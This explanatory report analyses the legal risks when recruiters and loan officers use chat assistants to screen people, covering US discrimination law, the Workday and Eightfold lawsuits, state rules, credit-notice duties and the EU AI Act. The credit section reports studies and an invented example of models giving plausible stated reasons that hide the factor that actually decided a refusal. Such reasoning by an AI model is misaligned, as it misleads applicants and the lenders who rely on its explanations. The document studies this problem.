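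The office therefore treats disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and reads all three steps in the employer's favour. An applicant would have to meet a strict standard of causation from the first complaint onwards. An employer would need to show only that its practice was a reasonable way of serving a valid purpose. Tests and background checks would be presumed job-related. An alternative practice would have to work equally well at no greater cost or burden, and if that were reasonably debatable, the employer would win.

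On that reading, our recruiter's employer could defend itself fairly easily, because asking software to compare résumés with a job advert is plausibly related to the job. A vague question about who would suit a young team would be harder to justify and might support an age discrimination claim.

However, the memorandum has limited force. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Zheliabovskii (2026) reports in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that private disparate-impact claims remain available. Applicants normally still have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but they can go to court even if the agency does nothing. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, reported that former agency leaders called the memorandum a risk to employers, who could rely on it and then lose in court.

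The memorandum also does not extend to age discrimination. In 2005, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims over age under a separate statute, and the Office of Legal Counsel thinks these claims do not raise the same constitutional problem. The change in federal policy has therefore not reduced the legal risk of a prompt that filters by graduation date or asks for "digital natives".

White and male applicants can bring claims too. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that disparate-impact law protects majority and minority groups equally, and the Supreme Court took the same view of disparate treatment in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Most of the newer chat models in Gao and colleagues' test slightly favoured women or people with Black names, so an employer that treats a bias toward women as harmless could face a claim from the men it rejected.

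The memorandum may also discourage audits. Bloomberg Government reports that it complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that finds a gap must decide how to respond, and the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if it is meant to alter the racial balance. Some corrections should be safe on either view. For example, if identical résumés get different answers because of the name, removing the name treats everyone the same. Dropping a legitimate requirement because one group meets it less often is riskier, and adjusting one group's scores afterwards is riskier still.

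### Is the four-fifths rule still in force?

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Office of Legal Counsel condemned the Guidelines in June 2026 but acknowledged that they were still in effect. The EEOC then put their repeal on its agenda. According to National Law Review's summary of the agenda, the EEOC projects a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but it had not issued the rule at the time of writing. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, stresses that such an agenda states an agency's intentions and does not change the law.

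The rule is therefore close to losing its main enforcer, but an agenda entry does not repeal it. The EEOC says even the planned repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. One of those agencies, the federal government's personnel office (OPM), has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis describes the practical impact of that change on private employers as limited.

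Repeal would also matter less than it might seem, because the four-fifths rule was never the legal definition of disparate impact. Applicants could still prove a disparity with selection rates and significance tests.

They may have less data, however, because the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workforce. Those reports can reveal an employer whose staff differ greatly in race or sex from its applicants, although they cover only people already employed and so cannot show whom a chat assistant rejected.

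The Guidelines do not create a general duty to audit either. A lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2025) argued that any AI used to screen, rank or recommend applicants becomes a selection tool that must be validated, meaning the employer must show that it measures something relevant to the job. That goes further than the Guidelines, which require no validation study if a procedure has no adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel argues, however, that an employer often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until it has checked. Employers are therefore under pressure to test, but our recruiter's employer did not break Title VII merely by failing to audit the chatbot.

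### Could the developer be liable under *Mobley v. Workday*?

The main case on software companies' liability concerns a dedicated hiring tool. Workday sells a recruitment platform that matches and ranks applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, one of the historically Black institutions that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race.

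Workday is not the employer, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding it liable. In July 2024 the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but it accepted that Workday could be an agent of the employers. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring authority to Workday by letting its software screen applicants. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the ruling relied heavily on how automated the software was and how much decision-making authority it had. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, doubted that most employers would describe their use of such tools as delegation.

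In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard for allowing this was low. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers, but Proskauer reports that the court did not consider this a reason to refuse. The injury the applicants shared was losing the chance to compete on equal terms.

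The ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that an agent could be liable only if its customers were (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Judge Rita Lin disagreed, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. Under *Raines*, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out on an employer's behalf. Lin also held that the plaintiffs had adequately linked their claims to California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. But she struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, and dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because the court had not given permission to add either.

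In September the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company contends that each customer turns on and configures the features, so a court would have to decide the agency question job by job. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It adds that, according to the plaintiffs' own declarations, they were rejected or heard nothing both from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

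That last comparison is weaker than it seems. BIN 1230 cites testimony that applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made over 27 million offers. About 8% of applications would have led to an offer, so rejection or silence is the normal outcome with or without the features. Workday's point about missing data is more troubling for anyone planning an audit. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages.

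The first requirement for applying the same theory to the company behind our recruiter's chat assistant is delegation. Workday's customers bought its software for recruitment and connected it to their vacancies. In our case, the employer signed nothing and didn't know about the account, and the developer didn't know that the recruiter was hiring. The recruiter may have handed over some judgement, but it's hard to call the developer the employer's agent when neither had agreed to the arrangement.

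The assistant did some of the work that *Mobley* treats as a hiring function, since fifteen applicants lost their chance because of its answer. But it didn't reject them in the employer's system or message them. The recruiter chose the question, decided how much to trust the list and contacted the applicants. A court could see the assistant as closer to a search engine or a reference book than to an outside recruiter.

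California's rule of direct liability doesn't solve this problem, because *Raines* requires that the agent act on the employer's behalf. Several large developers have their headquarters in the state, so the geographical link may be easy to prove, but the applicant would also need to show that the assistant had judged her application. Workday disputes this for most of the people in its case, even though its software is built into the employers' hiring systems. An applicant judged in a personal chat would have far less evidence.

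A claim against the developer of a general assistant therefore looks weak when a recruiter uses the assistant informally through a personal account. It would be stronger if the developer marketed a version for screening applicants or helped an employer configure one. A software vendor that builds a screening product on the same model is in much the same position as Workday, and is a more natural defendant than the model's developer.

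### Could a shortlist be a consumer report?

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, two applicants sued in early 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks for employment, and a similar Californian law. The case does not raise the question of discrimination. Eightfold, whose staff produced the comparison of impact ratios described earlier, uses its own language model to score candidates for employers. The applicants' central claim is that its "Match Score" is a consumer report, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026).

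If the score is a consumer report, applicants have rights that would make hidden AI screening much harder. An employer must tell an applicant that it will obtain a report and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it must provide a copy so that the applicant can dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs would have to show only that nobody followed these procedures, not that the score was biased.

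The complaint alleges that Eightfold goes beyond what applicants submit and scrapes personal data on over a billion workers, Bloomberg Government reports. The system also allegedly labelled people as a "team player" or an "introvert", according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argued that it makes software employers use to analyse information provided by applicants, and that the Act does not cover this, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

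To apply the Act to a chat assistant, a plaintiff would have to show that its developer is a consumer reporting agency. Such an agency regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee or on a cooperative basis, in order to supply consumer reports to third parties. The assistant evaluated twenty people's information, and the recruiter may have paid a subscription. But the plaintiff would struggle to show the required purpose, because the developer sells a general service and the recruiter both supplied the résumés and received the answer. Eightfold's defence would be stronger for the developer than it is for Eightfold, because the developer had gathered nothing about these applicants for the recruiter.

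Web search could change that. If the recruiter asks the assistant to look up each candidate, it may combine the résumé with news stories, social media posts and old court records, which looks more like assembling a report. The developer could still argue that its product is not meant to supply reports on people. Even a win for the plaintiffs in *Kistler* would leave that argument open.

### Local and state rules

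Only one of the rules in the table requires an independent bias audit.

| Rule | Does the recruiter's chat fall within it? | What the employer owes | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Yes if the list outweighs every other factor; probably not if it is one consideration among several | An independent bias audit within the year before use, and ten business days' notice to candidates who live in the city | A public summary of the audit |
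| California's civil rights regulations, October 2025 | Yes; it is enough that the system helps a person decide | No audit, but testing or the lack of it counts as evidence | Four years, including the system's inputs and outputs |
| California's privacy regulations, with duties on automated decisions from January 2027 | Only if the output replaces human judgement or nearly does, and only at businesses the state's privacy law covers | A risk assessment, notice, and usually a way to opt out or appeal | The risk assessment |
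| Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, January 2026 | Yes; the definition includes generative AI | No audit, but notice of AI use, and liability for discriminatory effects | No separate rule for AI in the Act |
| Colorado's replacement law, from January 2027 | Probably, if the list materially influenced the decision | No audit, but notice, an explanation of a rejection, and a route to human review | Three years |

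Local Law 144 covers an "automated employment decision tool", which means a computational process, based on machine learning or similar techniques, that issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. A list of five names fits the first half of this definition fairly well. A long written comparison of the candidates, with no scores or ranking, might not count as simplified output.

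The city's rules define the second half narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Our recruiter invited the five people on the list without opening the other files, which looks like relying on the output alone. A recruiter who read all twenty résumés and used the list to break a tie would probably fall outside the law. Whether the same assistant and prompt need an audit may therefore depend on how the recruiter uses the output. An employer can also avoid the duty by stating that its staff give the output little weight, which outsiders can rarely check.

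If the law applies, the auditor must be independent, with no part in developing or using the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results but doesn't have to reach any particular ratio. The audit should use data from past use of the tool, but test data is allowed when there is too little. The rules don't specify how to define the tool when each recruiter writes a different prompt, so an employer could publish an audit of a single prompt that no recruiter uses.

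The employer in our example could not have met these duties because it did not know there was anything to audit, but it could still face a penalty. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum as $1,500 per violation per day.

A penalty is unlikely in practice. Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, and applicants have no reason to complain about a chat they don't know about. The State Comptroller's review of December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

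California's civil rights regulations define an automated-decision system much more widely, to include any computational process that "facilitates human decision making" about employment. They exempt ordinary software such as word processors and spreadsheets, but only when it makes no employment decision. A recruiter who consults a chat assistant before making a hiring decision is using such a system. The regulations don't require an audit, but they make it relevant to a discrimination claim whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and what the employer did about the results.

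The record-keeping rule may have more effect on improvised use. The employer must keep for four years any data that goes into the system or results from it, which seems to cover both the prompt and the list of names. If the recruiter deletes the chat, the employer may have broken the rule without knowing the chat existed. Federal regulations already require most employers to keep hiring records for a year, but they were not written for chat threads.

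Under California's privacy regulations, a business avoids the rules on automated decisions if someone who understands the output considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A manager who skims five names from a chat model and approves them would struggle to meet that standard. The required risk assessment covers privacy harms in general, so an employer could complete one without calculating impact ratios.

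An employer violates Illinois's law on AI if it uses AI in recruitment or other listed employment decisions in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for such groups. Illinois applicants therefore have a claim based on effects whatever happens to the federal disparate-impact doctrine. The employer must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes, but the notice clause refers to employees, so it is less clear what notice it owes outside applicants.

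Colorado once had the most demanding law, a 2024 act that would have required employers to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and carry out yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new version requires notices and explanations instead of the assessments. Since lawmakers have changed the plan twice, employers should check the current text before January 2027.

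Connecticut took a simpler approach. Mills reports that since 1 October 2026 the state's Senate Bill 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law does not require anyone to test a chat assistant before using it, but an employer there could not answer a claim by blaming the assistant for the shortlist.

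## What is different when the decision is about a loan?

A loan officer can paste a borrower's file into a chat assistant as easily as a recruiter can paste a résumé. There is very little evidence of how often loan officers do, and none of the surveys below measured this.

The surveys cover AI at small lenders in general. In the *Annual Survey of Community Banks* (2026), run by CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, about 53% of respondents said they were piloting AI or using it in a limited way. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) quotes a risk adviser who says these banks use Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents. Staff seem to teach themselves. American Banker found that informal learning on the job was the most common form of AI training at community banks (61%) and credit unions (60%). In an August 2025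 survey of 106 lenders for Zest AI, which sells lending software, two thirds had a generative AI strategy or expected one by 2026, but such a strategy could rely entirely on approved tools.

One incident shows that customer data reaches unapproved tools. In May 2026, Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, discovered that someone had processed customer information with an unauthorised AI application. The data included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Pape (2026), in *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, reports that an employee had uploaded the data. Neither account connects the upload to a loan decision.

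An assistant can also affect a loan without recommending a decision. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists possible uses such as extracting figures from tax forms and payslips, summarising a borrower's explanations and drafting the credit memorandum. If the summary leaves out the reason for a missed payment, the loan officer may refuse the loan.

### Experiments on credit decisions

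In the first well-known experiment, from 2024, Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang took real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked several models whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusal more often and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In the 2024 version of the working paper, now called *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same rate. The gaps were widest for applicants with low scores.

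When Bowen and colleagues then told the model to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap shrank. Similar instructions worked much less well in hiring. But the loan prompts consisted mostly of a few financial figures, much like the bare prompts in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, so the result may not hold for more detailed prompts.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had open-source models act as loan officers. The prompt gave the applicant's income, credit score, debts and loan details, followed by a line stating that the applicant was white or Black. The models showed racial gaps in both approvals and interest rates. The study measured the average difference in rates. It also measured how often race changed the rate at all, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

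Stating the applicant's race outright is less artificial in a lending test than in a hiring test. American mortgage applications include a section on race, ethnicity and sex, which lenders collect for government monitoring. A loan officer who uploads the whole form may give the assistant the applicant's answers.

More recent experiments mostly signal race through names. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same credit score, income, location and loan terms, but with names typical of Black or white Americans. The models' decisions looked fair, but their internal representations did not. An applicant experiences only the decision, though a different prompt might cause the hidden difference to affect it. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant racial or gender gap in their lending tests, although they could not rule out a small penalty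 in rankings.

A model can also misread a file because of a name. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that arise when a lender processes a mortgage application. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The models were also systematically biased in whom they perceived as foreign, and this bias was linked to non-English names. It could lead a lender to ask an American citizen for immigration papers. A method for calibrating the models' confidence reduced the bias and raised the best F1 score to 83.6%.

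A recruiter's decision is usually yes or no, whereas a lender also sets a price and may demand more documents first. In the lending prompt of *AgentFairBench* (2026), the model must approve or refuse the loan and choose one of five interest-rate tiers. In one version, it may request an extra piece of information before deciding. An audit that recorded only approvals would miss a model that approved everyone but charged one group more. On a 30-year mortgage of $300,000, a rate of 6.75% instead of 6.5% costs about $50 more a month, or nearly $18,000 over the life of the loan.

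### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Federal employment law imposes no such duty on employers, so they can usually reject an applicant without explanation.

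The reasons have to describe what the lender actually considered. It isn't enough to write that the applicant did not meet internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Sexton (2026), in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*, quotes the lawyer Peter Idziak as saying, "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'"

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the same position in two circulars. In May 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In September 2023 it added that they may not tick the closest reason on the official sample form if the real reason is different. The duty does not depend on these circulars, because they explained what the statute and Regulation B already required.

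A traditional credit scorecard makes compliance fairly easy because it awards points for each factor and adds them up. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for debt level, 10 for time in the job and 30 for repayment history, and the averages for barely passing applicants are 45, 18 and 32. The shortfalls are 25, 8 and 2 points, so the notice should list debt first and time in the job second. Anyone with the scorecard can check the calculation.

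A chat assistant has no such list of points for the lender to inspect. When a loan officer asks it for reasons, it generates them the same way it generates the rest of its answer.

### Reasons that sound right and are wrong

Suppose a loan officer at a credit union pastes an application for an $18,000 car loan into a chat model and asks for a decision, with reasons to include in the letter to the applicant. The applicant spends 43% of her income on debt payments and has been in her job for eight months. Her income includes $900 a month in disability benefits. The model recommends refusal because of her high debts and short employment. Both reasons are accurate and very common in refusal letters.

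To find out what drove the answer, an auditor changes one part of the file at a time and submits each version 20 times. The results in this invented example are:

| Version of the file | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 3 |
| Debt payments reduced to 30% of income | 4 |
| Time in the job changed to six years | 3 |
| Both of these changes | 5 |
| $900 a month comes from wages instead of benefits, with nothing else changed | 17 |

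The stated reasons had almost no effect on the decision. The refusal depended on the source of $900 of her income, a factor the letter would not mention. A lender may consider whether a benefit is likely to continue but may not discount the income merely because it is public assistance. The letter would therefore be inaccurate and hide probable discrimination.

The fourth version of the file is needed because either weakness alone might be enough for a refusal. If so, removing only one would not change the answer, even though both were real reasons for it.

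Experiments show that this kind of mismatch is common. For *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked how often reasoning models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a quarter of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The hiring explanations that Karvonen and Marks searched fit these results. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues show that written reasons can omit what decided a loan, though they had trained the model to behave that way.

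Some of the reasons a model gives may still be accurate despite these results. High debt, for example, probably does lower the chance of approval in most models. But the loan officer can't tell from the text which reasons are accurate, and Regulation B requires the lender to give the ones that actually affected the decision. Asking the model again afterwards doesn't help, because it then writes an explanation for an answer it has already given.

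An inaccurate notice also harms the applicant directly. The woman in the example might spend a year paying off debts, apply again and get the same refusal. Since the notice is often an applicant's only evidence about the decision, she would have no reason to suspect that her benefits had counted against her.

If the loan officer reads the file, decides that the debts are too high and uses the assistant only to write the letter, the reasons can be accurate because they are hers. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examines another arrangement, in which a conventional credit-risk model makes the prediction and a language model explains it. The lender can then at least compare the explanation with the credit-risk model. If the assistant made the decision, the lender would have to run tests like those in the table for each refusal, which would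 take longer than assessing the application by hand.

### Disparate impact under Regulation B

For decades Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test". The CFPB now holds that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. In April 2026 it published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed the test, effective 21 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule also changed provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but it did not address the duty to give reasons.

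Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders have to follow the amended regulation unless a court sets the rule aside.

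How easily a rejected applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on the type of loan. Home loans fall under the Fair Housing Act as well as ECOA, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the Fair Housing Act to allow such claims, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A* (2026) notes. Suppose a chat assistant marks down applicants who recently changed jobs, and this excludes more Black applicants than white ones. A rejected mortgage applicant could still bring a federal claim based on that effect. An applicant for a car loan or credit card would now have to persuade a court that ECOA allows such a claim, despite the CFPB's reading that it does not.

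Disparate treatment remains illegal for every type of loan, so a name-swap test is still relevant. If the test showed that a lender's assistant treated otherwise identical applicants differently by race, and the lender kept using the assistant, the lender would find it hard to argue that the discrimination was unintentional.

Unequal approval rates are weaker evidence of discrimination in lending than in hiring, because applicants from different groups differ so much on the usual lending criteria. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) examined American applications from 2018 and 2019 and found that the gaps in refusal rates shrank by roughly half after accounting for differences between applicants. Credit score, income and down payment were important factors. A chat assistant that applied those three criteria identically to every applicant would therefore still refuse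 some minority groups more often. The rest of the gap could reflect discrimination or differences that the data do not record.

### Who has to test the assistant?

Lenders are responsible for the AI they use. Idziak tells mortgage brokers that they are responsible for what AI does in their underwriting, even if they bought it from a vendor. But American law does not require lenders to do a general bias audit and has no equivalent of the EU's special rules for AI that scores people's credit.

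The closest thing has been supervisors' guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer or cause by relying on a faulty model. It covers validating a model before use, monitoring it afterwards and checking products from outside vendors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 version in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), generative AI is outside the new guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions for examining credit-scoring models.

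The guidance therefore covers a simple scorecard at a large bank but not a chat assistant that recommends refusing the same loan, even though the assistant's reasoning is much harder to check. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative models still fall under the general risk-management expectations for banks. However, those expectations do not specify a test for bias, and the agencies have so far only announced that they will ask for information on banks' use of generative AI.

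In practice, examiners may matter more than the guidance. Sexton, citing Reuters, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks in routine examinations where they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and how people oversee it. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have published questions and risk tiers for their examiners. Most employers never face a comparable examination of their hiring. An examiner who asks for a list of AI systems will still miss a loan officer's use of a personal chatbot account, unless the bank has looked for such use itself.

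### Estimating race from a surname and an address

An auditor who wants to compare approval rates by race needs to know each applicant's race. Mortgage lenders generally collect it, but for most other consumer credit, Regulation B prohibits lenders from asking, to prevent them from using the answer. The CFPB says small-business lenders covered by a separate data-collection rule have until 1 January 2028 to comply. The usual substitute is to estimate race from surname and address. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, cites work on this method.

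The method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname. It then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. For surname *s* and neighbourhood *g*, the probability that the applicant belongs to group *r* is

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*k* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *k*),

where *P*(*g* | *r*) is the share of all members of group *r* in the country who live in that neighbourhood. The formula assumes that, within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

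Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 2 of every million white Americans, 30 of every million Black Americans and 2 of every million others. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.60 × 2 = 1.2, 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, which add up to 11.8. The estimated probability that she is Black is 10.5/11.8, or 89%. If she moved to a neighbourhood with 8 of every million white Americans and 1 of every million Black Americans, the estimate would fall to 7%.

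The auditor can weight each applicant by these probabilities or assign everyone to their likeliest group. Either way, some error remains. Suppose that 80% of the applicants labelled Black are Black and the rest are white, while 10% of those labelled white are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, then

measured gap = (0.80 − 0.10) × true gap.

If the true approval rates are 50% for white applicants and 39% for Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.78, below the four-fifths mark. The auditor would measure rates of 48.9% and 41.2%, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the mark. Because the measured gap is only 70% as large as the true one, detecting it also takes about twice as many applicants, which a small lender may not have.

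The errors can also exaggerate a gap. Black applicants who live in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white. If they have higher incomes and are approved more often, the applicants still labelled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. Because the label depends on the address, a lender that treats some neighbourhoods worse may appear to have a larger or smaller racial gap than it has.

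A name-swap test avoids this problem because the auditor chooses the names. But a loan file contains the surname and address that the method uses, so a chat assistant may be able to infer race from them too. Deleting the name removes only part of that information, and a mortgage lender cannot delete the address of the property it would finance.

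## Who must audit under European Union and British law?

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties in advance, whereas American employers outside New York City mostly face legal trouble only after a rejected applicant sues. The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The heaviest duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

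Those duties under the AI Act will not cover hiring and lending until 2 December 2027. Data-protection and equality law already cover both. Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act and relies mainly on these laws.

### What makes a system high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. A customer does not normally change the classification by using the product for something else.

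The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission would apply this test. They aren't binding, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Angene (2026) tells employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that they can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person make the final decision. One example in the draft guidelines is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and returns a ranking such as "top 5 candidates", which is what our recruiter asked a chat assistant to do. Recruiters can override the ranking, but the European Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision.

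Providers can exempt a system from the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. They can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like someone's performance at work, finances or reliability. Judging whether an applicant suits a job or whether a borrower will repay would almost always be profiling.

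The table shows how the draft treats tools intended for various recruitment tasks.

| Intended task | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Rank candidates for a vacancy | High-risk |
| Check applicants' backgrounds and flag unexplained employment gaps | High-risk |
| Decide which skills a job requires and write the description | High-risk |
| Write a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and skills | Exempt |
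| Organise the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Look for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt |
| Flag discriminatory wording in job adverts, using patterns set by experts | Not covered by Annex III |

A recruiter could ask one chat assistant to do all seven tasks, but each of the Commission's recruitment examples is a tool with a single defined task. The closest comparison is two chatbots for officials who decide on public benefits. One looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, and is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the individual case and is high-risk because its answers influence the decision.

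As the sixth row shows, an employer could use AI to audit its past decisions for bias without taking on high-risk duties, provided the tool does not affect current applicants. If the tool also evaluated individual recruiters, it would be profiling them and would lose the exemption.

For credit, Annex III covers systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, which can be a number, a ranking or a label. The draft includes ordinary loans and mortgages but excludes travel loans and premium credit cards. It also excludes company loans, even when the lender assesses the owner backing the loan. A system that sets the interest rate is covered only if it also assesses the borrower. A lender could therefore use a tool that charges one group more without the tool being high-risk, if a person or separate system assessed the borrowers.

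### What the provider and the deployer would have to do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and human oversight, and test its accuracy. The provider must also examine the training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, and register the system in an EU database.

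For hiring and credit systems, the provider does this assessment itself. Unlike New York City's law, the Act doesn't require an independent auditor or impact ratios. Technical standards should eventually specify what adequate testing involves, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on providers' quality management, only in October 2026. A developer could therefore test its assistant with a single prompt and have no published standard for judging whether that was enough.

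Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell applicants if they use one to make or assist decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Providers and deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

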